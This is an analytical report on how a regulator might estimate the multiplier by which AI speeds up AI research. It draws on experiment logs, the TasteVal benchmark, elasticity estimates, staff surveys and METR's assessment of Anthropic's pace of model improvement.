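OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, but an agent's workday may achieve much more or much less than a person's.

Experiments may be a better unit than hours. A new idea improves a model only after a person or an agent has tested it, and the test leaves a record of when it ran, how many chips it used and what the result was. Tests also need both labour and experiment compute, so a count of their results reflects a shortage of either one, which a measure of labour uplift can't do.

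### Useful results per month

A laboratory's throughput is the number of useful results it gets in a month. A result is useful if it leads researchers to adopt an idea or to drop one they would otherwise have pursued. Throughput depends on the laboratory's stock of chips, how many experiments it runs, how much compute each one uses, and how well it chooses them.

useful results per month = (experiment compute per month ÷ compute per experiment) × share of experiments that are useful

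The part in brackets is the number of experiments. Suppose Laboratory F spends a million chip-hours a month on experiments that take 1,000 chip-hours each, and 5% of them are useful. It runs 1,000 experiments and gets 50 useful results. AI then helps it catch bugs and stop hopeless runs early, which cuts the average experiment to 800 chip-hours. Better choices of experiments also raise the useful share to 7.5%. The laboratory now runs 1,250 experiments and gets about 94 useful results, 1.9 times as many from the same chips.

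### How well AI chooses experiments

A log records how many experiments a laboratory ran and how large they were, but not how well the laboratory chose them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. They wrote the tasks from scratch so that nobody could look up a solution.

In each attempt, a person or a model described experiments in words. A separate coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) and reported the results. Because every attempt used the same coding agent, differences in score came mostly from how well the person or model designed and interpreted experiments. An attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

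Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, many of them recently at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

The main measure is how much compute a model needs to reach a given score. If the best expert takes 40 chip-hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

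The quality of the models' final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The two trends can differ so much because the last improvements take the longest. Suppose an expert reaches 95 points after 20 hours and 100 points after 40. A model that finishes on 100 is then twice as efficient as one that finishes on 95 (an efficiency of 1 rather than 0.5), but its result is only about 5% better. A regulator who saw only the three-month doubling time for efficiency could badly overestimate how fast the results are improving.

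### From eight tasks to a whole laboratory

If Opus 5.5 did as well on a company's own research, letting it choose the experiments would be like having 2.3 times as much experiment compute. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast. There are several reasons not to use this figure as an estimate of any company's multiplier.

Each task gave researchers a quick and reliable score, which real research seldom does. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts had seen their scores. Companies also run many large experiments at once, whereas TasteVal allowed only one at a time on one chip.

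TasteVal also gave models problems that somebody else had chosen, so it doesn't measure how well a model can decide which problem should get the computing power. That skill is harder to score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) at Anthropic built a test of a related skill, using 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. They estimate that human researchers agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time.

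TasteVal provides little evidence about major discoveries. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality, and it found no component that was new to the literature. But it found none in the experts' submissions either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something.

TasteVal measures improvements in choosing experiments, which Cunningham and colleagues left out of their calculation. They estimated that research speeds itself up if each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds about 15% to research effort. On TasteVal, efficiency doubled with every 4.6 index points, a rise of about 16% per point. Jaffe and Sherburn find that this would probably be enough to sustain acceleration in a fully automated laboratory. If a third of research spending still went to people, it would be enough only under more favourable assumptions, and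 never if experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

### How far computing power holds research back

A laboratory with far more labour but the same chips would have to get more out of each chip-hour to speed up its research. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews that asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine a company replacing every employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Research labour would rise 900-fold. The copies would run on additional chips, so compute for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast.

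Most of the researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that experiments were already waiting for chips. Abundant labour could still help by monitoring every run and avoiding experiments based on unclear questions. It could also produce many more small experiments, which take people longer to code than to run. But some ideas work only at large scale. One researcher's example was training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may do nothing for GPT-2.

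These were guesses by five people from the interviewers' networks, made in March 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. Whitfill and Wu tried to use data on what companies had bought to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, the counterpart of σ in Kwa's model. An elasticity of 0 means extra labour is useless without extra compute, while one well above 1 means labour can largely replace compute.

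From 2014 to 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Whitfill and Wu examined how much OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek increased their compute per employee in response. Using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that compute per employee rises about 2.6% when the relative price of compute falls 1%.

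They then tried counting experiments near the scale of the largest models instead of raw compute. Those models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, even as chips got cheaper. The estimated elasticity was then −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0.

To see what the disagreement means for the multiplier, suppose labour and compute matter equally at the start. If σ is the elasticity, and labour and compute are both measured relative to their starting levels, then:

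research effort = [½ × labour^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × compute^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5 this simplifies to 1 ÷ (½ ÷ labour + ½ ÷ compute). With compute fixed at 1, a fourfold increase in labour raises effort to 1 ÷ (0.125 + 0.5), or 1.6. The table gives the results for other values.

| Elasticity | Research effort with 4 times the labour | Research effort with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58, from raw compute | 2.3 times | About 300 times |
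| 1 | 2 times | 30 times |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 0, from near-frontier experiments | No change | No change |

The five researchers' guesses of 2 to 20 times correspond roughly to elasticities between 0.5 and 1. Any elasticity below 1 limits what labour alone can achieve. At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of AI labour could more than double research effort in this example, so a ceiling of 3 would never restrict a company that didn't also buy more chips or use its chips better. At 2.58, the same ceiling could become the main restriction soon after full automation.

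Whitfill and Wu's data can't show which version is right. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although their second version is meant to study that number. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. A wrong ratio would matter little if it were equally wrong every year, but if the true ratio changed over time, both elasticities could be wrong. Tadepalli's newer model leaves out this bottleneck.

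TasteVal offers weak evidence that thinking can replace some compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by 38% and the total cost rose by 53%. The range of uncertainty includes no improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of staff. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling is probably too small a change to ask about. In the formula above, doubling labour multiplies effort by 1.33 at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 1.47 at 2.58, and no manager could perceive that difference. Ten times the labour multiplies effort by 1.8 and 4.6 respectively, so a regulator should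 ask about a tenfold increase instead.

### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies that each have 10 million chip-years of compute in total but very different amounts of labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
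| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | The median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company that hired rapidly | The level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. SlowCorp has much less labour than NormalCorp, and Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of a year to match what SlowCorp achieves in a full year. If losing that much labour makes a company ten times slower, he argues, gaining a similar amount should make it about ten times faster. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make 20 times as much algorithmic progress as NormalCorp. If labour hardly mattered, SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp, which is hard to believe.

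However, losing labour can hurt much more than gaining it helps. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat farm, where taking away most of the water ruins the harvest but adding 100 times more does little. The formula for research effort behaves the same way. At an elasticity of 0.5, cutting labour to a tenth divides effort by 5.5, while raising it tenfold multiplies effort by only 1.8. SlowCorp could therefore be slowed severely even if AutomatedCorp gained very little.

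Greenblatt doubts that today's balance between labour and compute is so special, because the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and neither input has become useless. One commenter replied that this growth was gradual, so researchers could adapt their methods. SlowCorp would suddenly have 625,000 chips per researcher and no methods suited to them.

Another commenter argued that near-frontier experiments are the true bottleneck, and that their number has not grown with compute because the largest models have grown too. Greenblatt answered that an automated company could aim for a smaller model. Training with a thousandth of the compute would allow many more full-scale experiments, though he estimated that the company would give up a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The commenter agreed that this might work. Chan and colleagues, in their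 paper on intelligence explosions, likewise conclude that the answer depends on whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs, which nobody outside the companies knows.

The thought experiment helps find inconsistent beliefs, but it can't provide a value for the elasticity, and the guesses it involves are about full automation. A regulator would learn more from companies' records of the experiments they run now.

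### An estimate from a company's logs

A regulator with access to a company's logs could proceed as follows:

1. Collect the record of every job on the company's research chips, and adjust chip-hours for faster chips.
2. Group jobs that test the same idea into one experiment, and separate experiments from final training runs and from the chips that run AI agents.
3. Draw random samples of experiments from the present and from a baseline period. Add every experiment that led to a change in the company's main models.
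4. Have outside reviewers judge which results were useful and how much each was worth, for example by how much training compute it saved. The reviewers should not know whether AI proposed the experiment.
5. Estimate total useful results per month in each period, and adjust for growth in chips and staff.
6. Have the company run a few randomly chosen projects without AI, on the same chip budget as similar projects that use it.

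The first two steps are fairly easy. Chan and colleagues, who proposed the 14 measures of automation, say that how a company divides its computing power is one of the more straightforward things to track. The third step includes every adopted change because a random sample could miss the few experiments that, as one of Forethought's researchers suggested, may account for most progress. The last step is the most disruptive, but without it the regulator can only compare the present with the past, when useful results may have been easier to find.

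The logs need to cover every model the company works on. In August, OpenAI placed security restrictions on its Astra model, and the chips allocated to a large category of training work on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. Increased work on other models offset about 85% of that drop. A regulator who watched only the most capable model would have thought that research had slowed sharply.

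Simply counting experiments would be worse. If Laboratory F adds 4,000 one-hour tests that produce nothing useful, its count rises from 1,000 to 5,000 while its useful results stay at 50. The count also depends on working habits. When Opus 4.8 did its own coding on TasteVal, it ran about three times as many training runs as when it directed a separate coding agent, and was no more efficient. If the regulator instead measured the share of experiments that are useful, a company near its ceiling could lower that share by adding worthless tests. The regulator should therefore measure the total value of the results, which worthless tests don't change.

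Extra experiments made possible by more hardware can also be mistaken for a speedup from AI. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, as researchers used its coding agent more. But it says its available compute has also grown significantly since 2025, and it doesn't estimate how much of the rise came from the agent and how much from compute.

Suppose Laboratory F doubled its chips while AI was improving its experiments, with no change in staff. It would get about 188 useful results a month, 3.75 times as many as before. Dividing by two for the extra chips leaves a factor of 1.9 for AI. But this assumes that twice the chips would have produced twice the results without AI, and the same researchers might have run out of good ideas to test. If doubling the chips alone would have raised results only 1.37 times, as Greenblatt's formula implies, AI's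 factor is 2.7. If the ceiling is 2, Laboratory F complies under the first assumption and violates the rule under the second, so the regulator has to choose how to correct for hardware before it reads the logs.

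## Estimating the multiplier by surveying researchers

A company's logs record what it did with AI, but calculating the multiplier also requires an estimate of what it would have done without AI. Its researchers are well placed to guess this. METR recommends that AI companies survey their staff because surveys are cheap and easy to run internally, but it warns that people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions accurately.

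Published answers rose from 1.15 in late 2024 to about 4 in March 2026, but much of the rise comes from changes in what people were estimating and who they were. A regulator who plotted the answers on one chart would therefore overestimate how much AI's effect on research had grown.

### What researchers have reported

| Date | Respondents | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 4 researchers at leading AI companies | Speed of AI progress, compared with having no AI from after 2022 | Median 1.15 |
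| 2025 | 132 Anthropic staff | Work done in the same time, compared with "before" | About 1.5 |
| November 2025 | 18 Anthropic staff, mostly heavy users | Productivity gain from Claude Opus 4.5 | Median 2, mean 3.2 |
| February 2026 | 16 Anthropic staff | Productivity gain from Claude Opus 4.6 | Mean 2.5 |
| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic research staff | Output with Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI | Median about 4 |
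| February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers, mostly outside AI companies | Value of their work, compared with having no AI | Medians from 1.4 to 2 |
| February to April 2026 | The same 349 people | Speed at their tasks, compared with having no AI | Median 3 |

Only the four researchers in 2024 were estimating something close to the multiplier itself. Everyone else was describing their own work.

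In its 2025 *Claude at Work Survey*, Anthropic asked its staff, "How does Claude currently affect your productivity?" The possible answers included "I get less done than before" and bands such as getting 20–40% more done in the same time. Respondents had to decide for themselves what "before" meant. According to Anthropic, they said they used Claude in 60% of their work.

For the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic recruited survey participants mainly from the 30 heaviest users of its coding agent. Each participant spent over two hours testing the model on their own research tasks before estimating a productivity gain. The card does not give the exact wording of the question. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from a similarly small group, whose estimated gains ranged from 30% to 700%, according to a comment on Redwood Research's post.

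The March 2026 poll, which METR describes as a poll on the workplace chat service Slack, had a clearer question. Anthropic asked people to compare their output with what they would have produced without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true uplift was somewhat lower than respondents reported, partly because many of them may not have thought carefully about the subtleties of the definition.

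METR worded the question about value in three ways in its own survey. It asked how many months people would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of a person, working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace that person, and what fraction of the value would remain without AI.

Newer system cards are less helpful. Mowshowitz noted in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the extended survey in the Claude Opus 4.7 card was about Mythos Preview again. The June card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a section on Anthropic's internal measures of research acceleration, but no section title mentions a staff survey. A regulator would need Anthropic to repeat the March question word for word to learn whether the fourfold figure has risen since then.

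### Why the answers do not form one series

The 1.15 measures the speedup in overall progress, while the 4 measures only the uplift to labour. A fourfold labour uplift would make overall progress about 1.3 times as fast by Anthropic's conversion and 1.75 times as fast by Greenblatt's. The comparable rise is therefore from 1.15 to somewhere between 1.3 and 1.75.

The wording of the question also changes the answer a lot. In METR's survey, the median estimate for speed was 1.5 to 2 times as high as the median estimates for value, though all of them covered the same period of work. Small extra tasks can account for such a gap. In METR's example, an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The academic counts as 3.9 times as fast, even if AI doesn't speed up the rest of the week's work.

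In its March question, Anthropic tried to exclude such extra work by asking only about projects that people would have worked on anyway. But METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now, including those they took on because AI made them quick. If so, the fourfold figure is closer to METR's figure of 3 for speed than to its figures for value.

Two of METR's questions about value should have produced the same result. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced half as much value that month without it. But METR found a meaningful gap between the two sets of answers, so at least some respondents had no firm estimate in mind.

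Comparing averages across surveys can also mislead. The commenter who quoted the Opus 4.6 survey compared its mean of 2.5 with the fourfold figure and concluded that Mythos Preview was 59% better for productivity. But the fourfold figure is a median, and a few high answers can raise a mean while barely changing a median. A single answer of 700% adds 44 percentage points to the average gain of 16 people. Even between the two Opus models, the mean fell from 3.2 to 2.5, and it is hard to believe that the newer model helped less.

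Some of the increase is probably real. METR found that people who use AI more report larger gains, so if the models had been equally good, the 130 research staff should have reported smaller gains than the 18 heavy users. Instead, their median was twice as high. The best source for a trend with constant wording is a question METR asked about three dates. The median respondent put the uplift at 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. That is a much gentler rise, though the first number relies on memory and the last is a forecast.

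### Felt and measured speedups

People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up their work. From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on tasks from their own projects and could use AI on only some of them. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR's later summary, but the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026). METR knows of no other study that has compared perceived and measured speedups for the same people.

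It is tempting to use this gap to correct later surveys, but there is more than one way to do so:

- **As a ratio.** If the developers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, they felt 1.25 times as fast as without it. They were really 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's fourfold figure by 1.5 gives 2.7.
- **In percentage points.** The developers thought their tasks took 80% of the time they would have taken without AI, and the true figure was 119%, which is 39 points higher. A fourfold speedup means taking 25% of the original time. Adding 39 points makes it 64%, a speedup of only 1.6.

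The first result is close to Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code, and the second is close to Greenblatt's guess. A regulator can't determine from the trial which of the two figures is right. The trial also involved only 16 people, using early-2025 tools.

METR tried to update the result in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks in total. This time AI appeared to cut the original developers' time by 18% and the new developers' by 4%, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part, as they did not want to work without AI even on half of their tasks.

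Some participants held back tasks they wanted to do with AI and never finished the ones they had to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble recording how long each task took. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the one it measured, and that AI was helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier. Because of the study's problems, there is no reliable measurement of how much people misjudge the help they get from current tools.

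METR's 2026 survey contains some signs that researchers still overestimate their gains from AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that this knowledge made them more accurate, but they may have overcorrected, or AI may be less useful for their work. METR also looked closely at seven people who answered 10 or more to at least two of the questions about value. It could see public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

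On the other hand, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, so people clearly feel AI helps them substantially. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the benefit when staff work faster.

### A survey that favoured low answers

Under a speed ceiling, a company would want its staff to report small gains. When METR examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it identified several ways a survey can encourage low answers. Anthropic had argued, relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

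The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recommends adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

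The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title named the safety level that Anthropic wanted to rule out, and staff read in the opening line that their answers would be a main input to that decision. The table with the key question was introduced as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this framing could lead staff to understate what the model could do, though it did not object to telling them the survey's purpose.

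Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer above the lowest one. Anthropic contacted them by direct message, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR pointed out that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Following up only with people who gave worrying answers can also bias a survey, even without pressure, because it corrects answers that are mistakenly high but not those that are mistakenly low. METR saw no evidence of strong pressure in this case.

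When Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its surrounding software. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it talked with respondents to clarify their answers, but it did not do so this time.

METR treated the small sample as a minor weakness, but it would matter more for an estimate of uplift. Suppose the typical answer is 4 and about two-thirds of answers lie within a factor of two of it. Chance alone would then give a 95% range of about 2.8 to 5.6 with 16 respondents, and about 3.5 to 4.5 with 130. A larger sample wouldn't remove bias. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed for its own survey responded, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI.

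Even a perfect version of Anthropic's survey would not have measured how much AI sped up research. METR notes that progress could accelerate massively if AI carried out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. Staff could truthfully say that AI had not replaced them even if the company were far above a ceiling on research speed. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a field of research.

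### A survey for a regulator

A regulator could get a more useful answer by asking about one recent project at a time. After looking up how long a researcher worked on a project, it could ask:

*Suppose nobody at the company had any AI tools, but you had the same colleagues, computing power and knowledge. How many weeks would you have needed to deliver something equally valuable?*

Dividing the answer by the actual number of weeks gives an estimate of serial labour uplift. The question is based on METR's version about months, which asks about equally valuable work so that a quick but unimportant website doesn't count as a large gain. It also states the baseline and asks respondents to imagine that everyone loses AI, as the definition of the multiplier requires.

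The regulator should draw the projects at random from company records and include abandoned ones. If researchers choose the projects, they may more easily remember those where AI helped a lot than those where it didn't help.

Managers should answer the same question about whole projects, because averaging individual answers can mislead. Suppose a project needs 10 days of coding and then 10 days of design. AI makes the coder four times as fast and doesn't help the designer. The average individual speedup is 2.5, but the project takes 12.5 days instead of 20, a speedup of only 1.6. METR also recommends surveying managers or people who study productivity, because they may give less biased answers than the people doing the work.

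In slightly different advice published by Redwood Research in April, Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who understand the different kinds of uplift than from a representative sample. A regulator can do both by giving every respondent a worked example, testing whether they understood it, and separately reporting the answers of those who did. Respondents should enter a number and a range instead of choosing a band. They should also say which models they used and for how long, since METR doubts that people can judge the limits of a model they have barely tried.

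An outside organisation should collect the answers and show the company only totals for groups large enough that no individual's answers can be identified. Greenblatt also favours a third party, partly because it would ask every company the same questions. If some answers need clarifying, the organisation should contact a random selection of respondents, whether their answers were high or low.

The regulator also needs to know how far respondents misjudge AI's help. It could ask a random sample of them to spend a day or two on standard research tasks, and randomly assign who may use AI. Suppose those with AI take two hours and guess that they would have needed eight without it, while those without AI take five. The perceived speedup is 4 and the measured one is 2.5, so respondents overstate AI's help by a factor of 1.6. The regulator could then divide the survey's result by 1.6.

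METR has suggested avoiding the problems of its second trial by using fixed tasks, which participants cannot withhold, or by running short, intensive experiments with higher pay. But a correction measured on a two-hour task may be wrong for a three-month project, especially if researchers spend much of that project deciding what to try.

Transcripts of work with coding agents, like those in METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), provide another check on researchers' answers. The time savings estimated from transcripts are a soft upper limit on uplift. If a researcher reports an uplift of 6 but the transcripts suggest that AI saved time by a factor of only 3 on the tasks where it helped, the researcher's answer is probably too high.

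Repeating the survey every few months with the same people would make it even more useful. If respondents always overstate their uplift by a factor of 1.6, a rise in their answers from 2.4 to 4.8 still means that their uplift has doubled. But introducing a ceiling could change the bias, because employees who own shares in their company would have a reason to give low answers, or to work slowly on the timed tasks when they have AI. The regulator should therefore run at least one round before it announces a ceiling.

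## Checking the estimate against the measured pace of progress

Code records, experiment logs and surveys all start from the help AI gives researchers and work forward to the speed of research. A regulator can check the answer from the other end, by looking at how fast a company's models improve:

1. Measure how many points a year the company's models gain on a capability index.
2. Divide by the rate in an earlier period to get the observed acceleration.
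3. Estimate how much of the acceleration AI caused, and convert that share into a multiplier.

METR made this check for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the result surprised many people, including METR's own team, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

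### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked inside Anthropic for roughly the hours of 2.5 full-time employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. They also saw employee surveys, measurements from different stages of training, and forecasts for a future model. They neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

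One of the most useful records was the date when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that these dates put models the company never released on the same timeline as public ones. An outsider who tracks only public launches can miss a model that is already being used to build its successor.

METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

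METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR says Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, though many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

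Outsiders can examine the index scores but must trust METR on much of the rest. METR considers this less than ideal, and notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

### How fast the index rose

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index relies on item response theory, a method that *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes as placing models and benchmarks on one scale. In the theory's simplest form:

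log(chance of success ÷ chance of failure) = model's ability − task's difficulty

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one 2.2 units above it succeeds 90% of the time. Because the scale covers both models and tasks, two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models link the tests.

In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. At the recent rate, Anthropic's models made as much progress in one year as they would have made in nearly two at the earlier rate.

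| Analysis | Observed acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay's fit, with a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview | 1.6 |
| The same, with the faster trend starting ten weeks later | 1.7 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

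The 95% interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

That assumption matters because capability has no natural unit. A degree Celsius is the same amount of heating at any temperature, but *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that nobody has a capability scale on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement. Suppose an index shows a gain of 15 points in one year and 29 in the next. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than their scores imply, correcting the index might shrink the second gain to 17 points. The acceleration, meaning the second gain divided by the first, would then be 1.1 instead of 1.9, although every model had given the same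 answers and kept the same rank.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

The estimate also depends on whether progress accelerated steadily or jumped once. Mowshowitz thinks that, from public models alone, someone could argue that capability jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept to its old trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that progress might slow again once training compute returned to trend, because Mythos Preview appeared to belong to a new tier of larger models. METR's data on unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible. Including the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and METR is confident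 that training compute did not start growing faster. But dprkay's fits show that a jump and a faster trend can both be present. On dprkay's reading, progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

The choice of earlier period may also bias the comparison. Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a while before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. For the field as a whole, the earlier period may instead make the increase look smaller. Epoch AI found that progress had already accelerated in 2024, around when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. A baseline that ended before developers introduced these models would therefore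 give a larger acceleration for the field than one that begins in March 2024.

METR's overall judgement of about 2 also draws on the evidence Anthropic redacted, and not everyone on METR's team agreed with it. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, such as coding problems with a clear pass or fail, and METR is unsure how far the gains extend to messier work. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

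### From a doubling to a multiplier

A doubling in the measured pace of progress can have causes other than AI. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was the main reason the faster pace continued.

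Anthropic's employees did not agree on what explained the measured pace of progress. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. But by dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and one called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

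There are two ways to turn 80% into a multiplier. Let the old rate of progress be 1 and the present rate 2.

The share could apply only to the increase over the old rate. That increase is 1, so AI adds 0.8 and everything else adds 0.2. Without AI, today's rate would be 1.2, so the multiplier is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.67.

The share could also apply to the logarithm, which suits causes that multiply each other's effects. The AI multiplier is then 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else multiplies progress by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, for a combined factor of 2.

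Both come to about 1.7. The two methods differ noticeably only when the acceleration is large.

| Observed acceleration | Multiplier if AI caused 80% of the excess | Multiplier if AI caused 80% of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Accounts of METR's work do not define the share precisely. Brinsa describes it as a share of "the increase", which suggests the excess. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, calls it a share of the acceleration, which could mean either the excess or the logarithm. The choice makes a difference of only 0.07 for METR's central estimate, but a regulator writing a rule should still choose one. The logarithm is better because the shares of several causes then add up to 100%, whatever order the auditors consider them in.

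The figure of 1.7 leaves out any speedup from AI during the earlier period. The four researchers surveyed in late 2024 gave a median estimate of 1.15 for that speedup. If that was right for Anthropic, the full multiplier is about 1.15 × 1.7, or just under 2. Four guesses are weak evidence for the size of the correction, but any earlier speedup would raise the result.

Harder ideas raise it too, because a laboratory without AI would have to continue from where Anthropic is now, with the easier ideas already gone. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this means for researchers. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The argument assumes that AI is roughly doubling overall progress:

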